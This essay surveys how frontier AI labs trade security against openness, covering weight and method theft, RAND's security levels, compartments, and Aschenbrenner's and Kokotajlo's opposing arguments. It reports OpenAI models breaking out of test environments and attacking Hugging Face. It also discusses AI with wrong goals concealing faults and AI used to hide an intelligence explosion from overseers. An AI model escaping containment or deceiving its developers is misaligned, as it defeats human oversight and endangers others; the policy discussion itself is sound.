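# Security, Openness and Research Culture Inside AI Labs

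## What AI labs guard and how they guard it

AI labs are the companies and research groups that train large artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier labs, which work on the most capable models of their day, keep much of that work secret. One reason is to protect a commercial lead, and another is worry about what a hostile state or a criminal group could do with a stolen model. But a rule that keeps a method from a spy will usually also keep it from colleagues in the same lab, and sometimes from the people who check that the model is safe. People disagree about how labs should settle this conflict, and those on different sides often have different secrets or different outsiders in mind.

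### Weights, methods and facts

A model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the obvious thing to steal. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters and monitoring in the lab's own service. A thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less for every thousand tokens (fragments of words) that a finished model processes.

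Model weights are hard to steal partly because they are so large. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and shows up in network traffic. Anthropic has begun to use this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. To illustrate with invented figures, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave at one megabyte per second, while a five-kilobyte page describing a training method would take less than a hundredth of a second.

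An algorithmic secret is unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, and an employee can carry it out of the building in their head. The same is true of a model's architecture, its internal design, which labs treat as one of their most closely held secrets. RAND set architecture aside in 2024 as harder to secure than weights, because it is small and many more people need to know it, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers making the model run faster. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) took up this harder problem and saw no strong link between how valuable such a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

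Methods are worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one ready-to-use model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A method may therefore be very valuable to a rival lab but worth little to a criminal gang, unless the gang can find a buyer.

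Labs also want to keep simple facts out of the press, such as that a new model exists, how it behaved in a test, or that something went wrong. Anyone can pass on such a fact in a text message, which a cap on outgoing data won't catch. It is also less clear who a leak would harm. News that a line of research has worked can help a competitor, but news of an accident mostly embarrasses the company, and regulators and the public have a better claim to it than to any training recipe. Yet a security rule covering an unreleased model restricts information about its accidents as well as its design.

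### The attackers

Rival companies most want a lab's methods, and can get some of them by hiring people who know them. They can also learn from a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes new restrictions at OpenAI that came after the Chinese lab DeepSeek was accused of training its own systems on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek had not commented on the allegation, and OpenAI said no specific incident had prompted its measures. Distillation works through the product a lab sells, so restricting what employees may tell each other doesn't stop it.

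States have the most ways to attack a lab. An intelligence service can hack, bribe, blackmail, tap communications, compromise a supplier or get its own candidate hired. Criminal groups have fewer resources and mostly look for something to use or sell. Insiders make all of these attacks easier. Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether out of a grievance or because an outside party has recruited them.

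The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The concern was greater for algorithmic secrets. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 report ranked human intelligence, the recruiting and sounding out of people, as the top risk. They also saw a major risk in well-meaning employees accidentally revealing something in casual conversation or a conference talk. This is awkward for security programmes in research organisations, because researchers also learn from one another through these conversations and talks.

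RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale for these threats that later work has adopted. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the attacker a lab should be able to withstand. SL1 is meant to stop an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and SL2 most attempts by a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 is meant to stop a team of ten with several months and $1 million, or an insider. SL4 is designed for the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, with about a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million. SL5 is designed for a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure, but by RAND's definition, even a lab at this level could only plausibly claim to stop most such operations. RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach in 2024, and a first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026.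 The more than 100 controls that Anthropic announced in 2025 are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, which is somewhere near the middle of the scale. The scale does not specify which level a given lab needs, and experts disagreed most about its upper end. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

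### The measures

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person sees only what their own work requires, as in the military's "need to know" rule. OpenAI uses a version called information tenting, in which only staff admitted to a project may see or discuss it. The opposite arrangement is a monorepo, a single store of most of a company's code that anyone with access can read.

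Other measures limit what people can do with the information they reach. A lab can keep its internal systems off the internet unless someone approves a connection, so an intruder has no easy way to send anything out. Two-person approval requires a second person's consent for access to the weights or to an especially sensitive method, so a thief has to recruit or trick someone else. Activity logs record who opened what, and software can flag odd patterns, such as one employee requesting material from many unrelated projects. Some schemes put a different hidden mark in each copy of a document so that the lab can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

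Staff vetting begins with background checks on new hires. Stricter vetting also requires staff to report personal relationships and get foreign travel approved in advance. Nationality matters because American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". In prepublication review, someone checks researchers' papers, blog posts and sometimes social media for secrets. Contracts can continue to restrict employees after they leave. Nondisclosure agreements protect information, while non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticize a current or former employer.

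A lab may also keep secret how its defences work. If a defence relies on attackers not knowing how it works, engineers call this "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how these measures combine by following one request through their version of the five levels. An imaginary lab has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data so that her team can decide what to collect next. At the first level, which has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At the second, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary. At the third, each team has a codeword and its own nondisclosure agreement. A researcher with clearance for the recipe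 writes a sanitized account, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between those two teams. At the fourth, two people must approve, and her copy carries a unique mark. At the fifth, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who lack clearance for technical content, a security officer reviews the answer, and she receives it on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

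The scenario illustrates well how an attacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets less at each step. It is less informative about how the system would serve a researcher like Dr. Chen, because she asks a well-formed question and somebody on the other side knows what would answer it. Research is often untidier, and a researcher who does not yet know what to ask will get nothing from a system that releases answers only to stated questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty at the top level, where staff in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

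In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 staff who may all talk to one another, there are 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). Dividing the staff into 20 closed groups of 50 leaves 1,225 pairs in each group and 24,500 in all, about 5% of the original number. A spy in one group can then sound out only 49 colleagues instead of 999. The same limit applies to honest researchers, who can't ask for help from someone in another group who has already solved their problem.

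The count wrongly treats every conversation as equally useful, when most of the 499,500 pairs would never have had anything to discuss. It also leaves out go-betweens. If every group appoints two people who may speak to their counterparts elsewhere, the lab adds only 760 pairs, but an idea can now travel from any group to any other. It will do so only if the go-betweens notice that it matters, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know the names of those 40 people. How much research a compartmented lab loses therefore has to be measured and can't be calculated from the number of pairs.

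### Four kinds of openness

People who call a lab open or closed may mean any of four things. One is openness among colleagues, which compartments restrict. A lab can be very open in this sense and still tell outsiders nothing, as with a company that has a shared monorepo and a ban on publishing.

Openness towards science means publishing papers and code, giving conference talks, and sometimes releasing model weights for anyone to download. It lets people outside the lab check a result and build on it, but the lab cannot take back what it has published.

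Labs can let a few chosen evaluators see what the public does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits in which outside experts get deep access to a lab's models, records and staff. Only part of the audit team would see some of the most sensitive material, on the lab's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Boards and executives would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Labs can also use a secure research environment, a computing system in which people can run experiments on protected material without being able to take it out. The contract with an outsider may include a redaction right, which allows the company to remove information from the outsider's report before publication. A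 broad redaction right could let the company remove embarrassing findings as well as secret ones.

The fourth kind is openness towards regulators and the public. It matters most for internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work before or without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internally deployed model leaves none of the traces that let outsiders follow a released one, such as user reports and press coverage. Governments therefore generally cannot tell which systems a company is running, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. Regulators may also receive information that the public does not. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires companies to give the state confidential summaries of risk, though Kwon and Casper note that it does not require the underlying test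 data.

A lab can close one of these and open another. It could bar most of its engineers from discussing a model but let an embedded evaluator read the model's test results. It could also publish a model's weights but report nothing about how it uses the model internally.

There are three competing views on how a frontier lab should combine security and openness. The security-first view is that labs must impose strict security now, and that doing so is worth the harm to research. The open-development view is that secrecy harms science, safety and accountability more than it protects them. The selective-access view is that labs should keep their designs secret but show chosen outsiders the evidence on risk.

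## The case for locking labs down

The best-known statement of the security-first view is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the book-length essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive by about 2027. He argues that labs' secrets determine who leads in AI, that labs' security in 2024 would not stop a state from stealing them, and that good security takes years to build. He concludes that labs should accept the friction of tighter security now.

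### The argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner thinks methods needed protection sooner than weights. They needed it already in 2024, because labs were then working out the techniques that later systems would depend on. He thinks stealing GPT-4's weights would have done China little good, but that if a system could do AI research by itself, a country far behind could use its stolen weights to automate its own research at once.

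He estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. Over four years, that is a factor of 100. His figure is close to the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a halving every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. He concludes that stealing the methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he guesses that American export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold.

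A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would still be ten times behind in computing power after stealing every method. But Aschenbrenner expects China to be able to outbuild the United States in data centres. If he is right, methods are the American advantage most worth guarding.

On the second premise, he lists what intelligence services are known to have done, such as infiltrating a nuclear programme whose computers were cut off from the internet and stealing 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He contrasts this with labs where thousands of people could access the most important secrets and almost nobody had been background-checked. Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps had the best security, rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He also cites an unnamed expert who estimated that, even after a private crash programme on security, China could probably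 steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. This estimate is hearsay, though RAND was similarly doubtful about SL5.

The third premise is that labs must start work on security well before they reach AGI. Protecting weights from a state requires new hardware and differently designed clusters, which take several rounds of testing to get right. A developer that reaches AGI before its security is ready must either press on with a system it cannot protect or wait while its lead shrinks. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the short timeline behind this premise. If AGI is further off, labs have longer to harden their systems, and methods stolen today will be old by the time they would matter most. Aschenbrenner also forecast that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. None of the thefts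 and intrusions described below shows such a leak, but this is only weak evidence against him because a successful intelligence operation would normally stay hidden.

Aschenbrenner argues that even if security slows a lab by 10%, keeping an edge built at 90% of full speed is better than losing the whole edge to theft. This compares total theft with none. If a rival would otherwise get half of the lab's new methods, a 10% slowdown increases the lab's edge only if security cuts the rival's share below about 44%, since 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly 0.5. With a 30% slowdown, the share must fall below about 29%. If the rival would otherwise get only a tenth, a 10% slowdown can at best leave the edge unchanged.

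The 10% is an assumption. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Aschenbrenner that labs are far from able to stop a state, but predicts that state-proof security would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". That is easy to believe given the measures Aschenbrenner lists, which include having researchers work in sealed rooms of the kind used for classified intelligence, monitoring staff constantly, and requiring several people to approve any code before it runs.

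He has two better answers about the burden of security. A lab that tightens security step by step will suffer less than one that has to do it all at once when the government insists. And perhaps only dozens of people need the implementation details of a breakthrough, so a lab could vet and watch them closely without treating everyone the same way. He points to quantitative trading firms, whose staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation and yet mostly don't. The comparison is more useful for theft by competitors than for a lab whose staff an intelligence service is trying to recruit.

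### Lead time as a safety margin

The argument so far is about national power, but part of it should also interest people who care mainly about accidents. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months. Only the longer lead would let a developer spend an extra six months on alignment research (making AI systems do what their developers intend) just as AI begins to speed up its own development. Theft can turn the longer lead into the shorter one overnight, forcing even a careful developer to race.

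A stolen model is dangerous even if nobody is racing to build AI, because a terrorist group does not need to be ahead of anyone to do harm with it.

But a lead only makes it possible to slow down, and somebody still has to decide to do it. The relevant lead is also the one over the nearest competitor. If an American lab is two years ahead of China and two months ahead of another American lab, it has two months to spare, and better protection against foreign spies won't give it more. It could slow down for longer only if the two labs agreed to do so together or their government made them.

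*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, argues that framing AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous contest Aschenbrenner describes more likely. His own essay leaves him open to this objection, because he takes comfort in the thought that the Chinese government has not yet grasped what AGI would mean and so has not made its most extreme efforts to steal it. A crash security programme, run in public view and justified in his terms, might well draw that government's attention. Less conspicuous improvements, such as better account protection, would carry much less of this risk.

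### What happened in 2026

People who hold the security-first view can now cite complaints from inside a lab as well as predictions. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by NDTV, that staff had been raising security concerns with company leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They complained, among other things, that anyone with access to the company's monorepo could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, and that nobody regularly reviewed the security of internal tools. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It has also moved engineers onto security work.

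Aschenbrenner was one of those who warned about lab security. In 2023 he wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some directors after a hacker took details about GPT-4 in a breach that OpenAI did not make public. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) that OpenAI rejected his description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach before he joined.

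In a related warning, two employees told OpenAI executives by email that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly to keep the release on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Although this was a containment failure and not a theft, it is evidence that security suffers when it conflicts with a release date. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some development.

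In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting an audio recorder in a conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on January 20. OpenAI's security team found the thumb-sized recorder on September 30, plugged into the back of a television. The Los Angeles Times, in *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026), reported that the recorder was listed for $24 on Amazon and that OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card. The company has seen no sign that the engineer improperly accessed model weights or source code.

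Even if prosecutors are right about the device, it is unclear what the former OpenAI engineer was doing. He is charged only with intercepting conversations, and prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft. Shortly afterward, in a November filing, they said that his own computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). At the bail hearing on November 24, prosecutors said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, but the judge released him and said there was "no spy story" at present, the Hindustan Times reported in *'No spy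 story'*.

The Google case has gone further through the courts. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former software engineer there, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken documents about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, while pursuing business ventures in China. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts, finding that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters's November report still describes the conviction as one for theft on behalf of China. The theft counts stood, and Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He is appealing. The same judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial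 Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is therefore poor evidence of a Chinese state operation but rather good evidence of weak defences, since Ding went on uploading files for almost a year, despite the theft's feebleness and Google's reputation for strong security.

Security firms also got in. Hacktron AI said three of its researchers had reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the monorepo, in July. In late October, Cathedral Systems said it had reached Anthropic chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Neither firm is known to have reached any weights, but Hacktron's team of three was much smaller than the team of ten attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

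### Which of these would compartments have prevented?

Ding's job gave him access to the information he took, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. Narrower compartments might have reduced how much he took, which included information about everything from chips to networking equipment, but a need-to-know rule can't keep an engineer away from his own work. Ordinary monitoring could have caught him far sooner, because he was sending files to a personal cloud account and a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Google noticed when he transferred more files while he was in China.

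The OpenAI engineer was not authorized to enter the conference room, so a compartment already existed on paper, but the room had no camera at the time. A camera, a better lock or regular searches would have addressed the problem without restricting conversations between researchers. Strict compartments could make such a room more attractive to a spy, because the executives in it can discuss projects that their staff have to keep separate.

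Compartments help most against the intrusions. Better account protection might have kept the intruders out, but compartments limit the damage when that protection fails. OpenAI played down the 2023 breach by noting that the hacker reached only channels open to the whole company. But those channels contained details about GPT-4, and restricting those details to a smaller group would have limited the loss.

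Holders of the security-first view can fairly object that these are the wrong cases to judge by, because careless thieves get caught and security firms report what they find, while a competent intelligence service does neither. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that Ding was caught only because he did other foolish things. The known cases therefore probably overstate how much ordinary security would achieve against a state, and they don't show how much compartments would add. They do firmly support the parts of his programme that burden researchers little, such as monitoring transfers and protecting accounts, which he too calls low-hanging fruit.

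### Short-lived secrets and lasting costs

Most training methods lose their value over time. At the rate of progress cited above, a rival who misses a method that doubles efficiency can expect to reach the same efficiency about eight months later, though by then the leader will have improved further. Keeping one method secret therefore only delays rivals. A lab can maintain its lead by guarding all its methods, but it must then keep its restrictions permanently because it will always have newer methods to protect.

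A well-timed delay can matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner's example is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. Early the next year a German physicist measured graphite wrongly. Without Fermi's figures to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner regards as the mistake that doomed it. The episode supports keeping selected results from outsiders, but not separating colleagues from one another, since Szilard knew about the measurements and could discuss them with Fermi.

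A lab could follow that example by restricting a result for a fixed period and then reviewing the restriction. Weights that would help someone build a weapon need longer protection, since they can still do harm after a better model appears.

### Why firms choose speed

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that companies will accept even a modest slowdown. In a post that Reuters quoted, he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Competitive pressure explains the ignored warnings better than carelessness does, and it gives less reason to hope that a company would use a protected lead to slow down for safety.

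Aschenbrenner agrees about the incentives and calls the problem a tragedy of the commons. If one lab alone accepts a 10% slowdown for the sake of security, it falls behind its domestic competitors. The country gains little, because a foreign intelligence service can steal similar methods from whichever lab is easiest to enter. If every American lab accepts the same slowdown, none loses ground to another and the intelligence service has no easy target left. His argument is therefore much stronger for a rule that binds every lab than for a lockdown by one company. He also wants the government to supply much of the security, because companies cannot imprison people for leaking secrets and have little experience of fighting intelligence services.

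## The case against developing AI in secret

If every American lab locked down with the government's help, as Aschenbrenner wants, a few organisations would be developing AI in secret. Some advocates of open development object as scientists, arguing that nobody should trust a result outsiders can't test and that discoveries belong to everyone. Others fear that secrecy makes accidents and seizures of power more likely.

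### Knowledge as common property

*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), is the classic statement of the scientific argument. It describes four norms that scientists feel bound by. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, regardless of the race, nationality or standing of the person making it. What Merton called "communism" means that findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Disinterestedness means that scientific institutions reward honest work, whether or not individual scientists are selfless. Organized skepticism means examining the evidence before judging a claim.

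Secrecy conflicts most directly with the norm of common ownership, and Merton called it "the antithesis of this norm", but his remarks on honesty may matter more for AI labs. He saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest, and he attributed the rarity of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts. He thought the temptation to cheat grows when the audience consists of laypeople who can't tell a sound claim from a false one. Investors, customers and journalists are in that position when a lab announces a result without explaining its methods.

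Merton knew that companies follow another rule, and cited an 1897 American court decision allowing inventors to withhold their inventions from the public. Scientists don't always follow his norms either. Aviles and Vertesi (2026) read his essay as an account of how science ought to work, written while the Nazis were dismantling German science. *Normative dissonance in science*, a survey of 3,247 American scientists with federal health research funding, found that respondents on average saw their colleagues breaking the norms more than keeping them. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), which followed 42 scientists who studied the lunar rocks, proposed that science also has a set of opposing norms. A secretive lab therefore departs less from ordinary practice than from the ideal, but the case for outside checks is stronger if scientists aren't virtuous.

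Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, defends openness on similar grounds today. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that "if an advance is not published, it's not research, because you can fool yourself". He has seen ideas in corporate labs rise through the hierarchy and come to look amazing because nobody challenged them.

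A large lab can supply some of this criticism itself because it employs many people who can spot mistakes. But those people share an employer and often a stake in the result, and dividing the work into compartments reduces how many of them can check it. LeCun's warning therefore applies more strongly to a compartmented lab than to one that just doesn't publish.

LeCun also claims that secrecy slows a lab down, and that a problem a team can solve in secret probably wasn't very hard. The frontier labs look like a counterexample, because they keep much of their work secret and still build the most capable models. LeCun could reply that they have been scaling up the transformer, an idea Google published, whereas human-level AI will need several new ideas that no single lab is likely to have. If existing methods are enough, secrecy will slow a leading lab much less than he thinks, though its researchers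 would still be in danger of fooling themselves.

Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that others can check it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimates that the share of empirical AI research others could reproduce rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, based on how well papers document their work, not on attempts to repeat it. By this estimate, more than a third of the work published in 2024 could not be reproduced, and the estimate excludes work that labs never publish.

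Releasing a model's weights is not enough for open science, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) warns against equating the two. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without knowing what data went into it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that what scientists know about a model determines what they can conclude from using it. For example, a high score on a set of maths problems is poor evidence of reasoning if the model saw the answers in training, and that is hard to rule out without knowing the training data.

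### A few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about who will be in a position to stop a disaster. He makes his argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030. His definition of AGI is stricter than Aschenbrenner's, since it requires a system to match the best humans at every cognitive task.

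He guessed that labs in 2025 typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects them to hide AGI for longer, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Hiding it will also be easier, because a lab whose AI does much of the research needs to tell fewer employees.

Kokotajlo predicts that in that situation a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. He expects companies to tell the President, partly because a President who already knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak.

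This matters because developers may not get a second chance to fix one kind of fault. Engineers can notice and correct most faults. But an AI system with the wrong goals might try to stop its developers from noticing, and if it were more capable than they were and had wide access to their computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo compares AI with rockets. SpaceX understands its rockets far better than anyone understands a neural network, and they still blow up, but its engineers can then find the cause and launch again.

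To illustrate how more reviewers might help, suppose each has a 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw, independently of the others. Thirty reviewers would then have about a 26% chance of finding it, and 300 would have about a 95% chance. Kokotajlo hopes openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

But real reviewers are not independent. If all 300 read the same safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use) and the lab has left out the one test that would reveal a flaw, they will all miss it. This is a good reason to let outsiders also experiment on the models, as he proposes. Somebody must then act on what they find, and he concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. OpenAI employees have already warned executives who were in a hurry.

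His second concern is that if the AI does exactly what its developers want, a few leaders will control a capability nobody else has and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which leaders who fear prosecution for earlier recklessness ask their AI how to avoid a trial. He used to think the best protection was for well-meaning people to get to AGI first, but now expects that even they would be tempted.

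A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that publicity would help. The commenter argues that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent system will hold the power, and that the US government might take over that role if the developers went public. This is a fair objection to the view that openness would be enough. Still, legislators and courts can't restrain a project they have never heard of, and Kokotajlo claims only that openness would make the worst outcomes less likely.

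### Could a lab hide rapid progress?

Kokotajlo's warning would matter less if labs couldn't keep such a secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether they could. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems, and the cycle keeps getting faster. The post lists several obstacles to hiding one: training might require constant contact with customers, hundreds of employees might talk, foreign spies would probably find out, satellites can photograph data centres, and investors like to see products.

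The main reply is that AI workers keep secrets better than people do. A company can record everything they do, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. A handful of scientists could direct thousands of them, while other AI systems watched the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing. The post also imagines AI assistants that track what each employee is allowed to learn and release information as the work requires. Such an assistant could help researchers in a compartmented lab who don't yet know what to ask for. It would also make it easier to keep those researchers ignorant of what the company was doing.

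Money is a harder problem. The post's working estimate of the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, though it notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A lab could also earn revenue by selling weaker models and keeping the best for itself. Companies are already building data centres quickly, so outsiders might not notice anything unusual. An employee who announced on social media that an intelligence explosion had begun might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. Commenters replied that logs or internal documents would be much more convincing. The post concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible".

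Some researchers closer to the work also expect secrecy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could significantly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. The rest gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

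The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, participants pointed out that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. The main reason to expect a release, also raised in ten interviews, was that labs need revenue and investors. A lab could meet part of that need by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one secret.

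These percentages come from 25 interviews, not a survey of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. They found ten participants through contacts and recommendations. They found another seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so people who take the scenario seriously are probably overrepresented. One researcher coded the interview themes, and the team had Anthropic's model Claude sort the participants' positions. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages. Participants' predictions that labs will hide a model are not evidence that any lab is doing so.

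### What rivals and attackers would gain

The strongest objection to openness is that a lab can't inform its critics without also informing its rivals and attackers, and it can't take the information back. The physicists Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard argued over a similar danger in 1939, when Szilard wanted to keep research on nuclear fission unpublished.

LeCun accepts that companies won't publish work close to a product, and that they could set a higher bar for publication on safety or geopolitical grounds, though he thinks this would slow their progress and lead some scientists to refuse to join. He is much more dismissive of concerns about misuse. In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. He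 is more afraid that a few American and Chinese companies will control the assistants through which people get their information. He thinks weaker open models wouldn't solve this because people will use whatever works best.

The printing press is a poor comparison for the most capable models. A reader still has to understand a dangerous book and do the work it describes, while a model can do part of that work. LeCun gave no evidence in the speech for his low estimate of the danger, and the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is a reason to take cyberattacks more seriously than he does. His worry about control of information is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against an estimate of that danger.

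Kokotajlo once shared the worry that openness would speed up a race that the least careful developer might win. He now believes that rivals are already going about as fast as they can, and that China will learn what is happening through spying whether or not the American public does. He points out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. Most of what a safety case contains wouldn't help a competitor build faster, and he expects officials and lab leaders to exaggerate the harm of releasing it.

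This reply depends on labs remaining easy to spy on. If Aschenbrenner's programme worked, China would learn something new from a public list of what a lab's internal models could do, including that a line of research had succeeded. Kokotajlo also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a company uses internally. A foreign intelligence service could then try to recruit any of them, and a rival could try to copy the models by distillation.

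A smaller group of reviewers would be safer, but whether it would be good enough depends on how hard the flaws are to find. In the toy calculation, 300 reviewers catch most flaws that each reviewer has a 1% chance of spotting, and another 9,700 add little. If each reviewer's chance is one in 10,000, 300 reviewers find the flaw only about 3% of the time, compared with about 63% for 10,000 reviewers.

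### Publishing methods or publishing risks

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that makes its models much better at AI research, and keeps the resulting model for its own use. By LeCun's standard, the discovery counts as research only once the lab publishes the method and other scientists can test it. Kokotajlo's proposals don't require the lab to publish the method, but he would have it publish the model's test scores and safety case, invite public comment, and let employees criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission. He would also keep the weights out of terrorists' hands.

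The public would need to see the scores to know that the lab was automating its research, and other scientists would need the method to replicate the work. LeCun and Kokotajlo also disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive. LeCun told the UN audience that it will take much longer than two or three years, so he sees little danger in spreading methods now. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast has reason to fear that a published method would help more developers, some of them careless, reach the same dangerous capability.

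Methods and risks are also hard to separate in practice. If a safety case claims that training has removed a model's tendency to deceive people, a critic will want to know how the lab trained it, which may be what the lab is keeping secret. Kokotajlo doesn't specify how much a lab could leave out of the public version of a safety case. The more the argument depends on such details, the less of it the public can check, and the stronger the reason to show the full version to a few outsiders who agree to keep it secret.

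## The case for secrecy with outside evaluators, and its first tests

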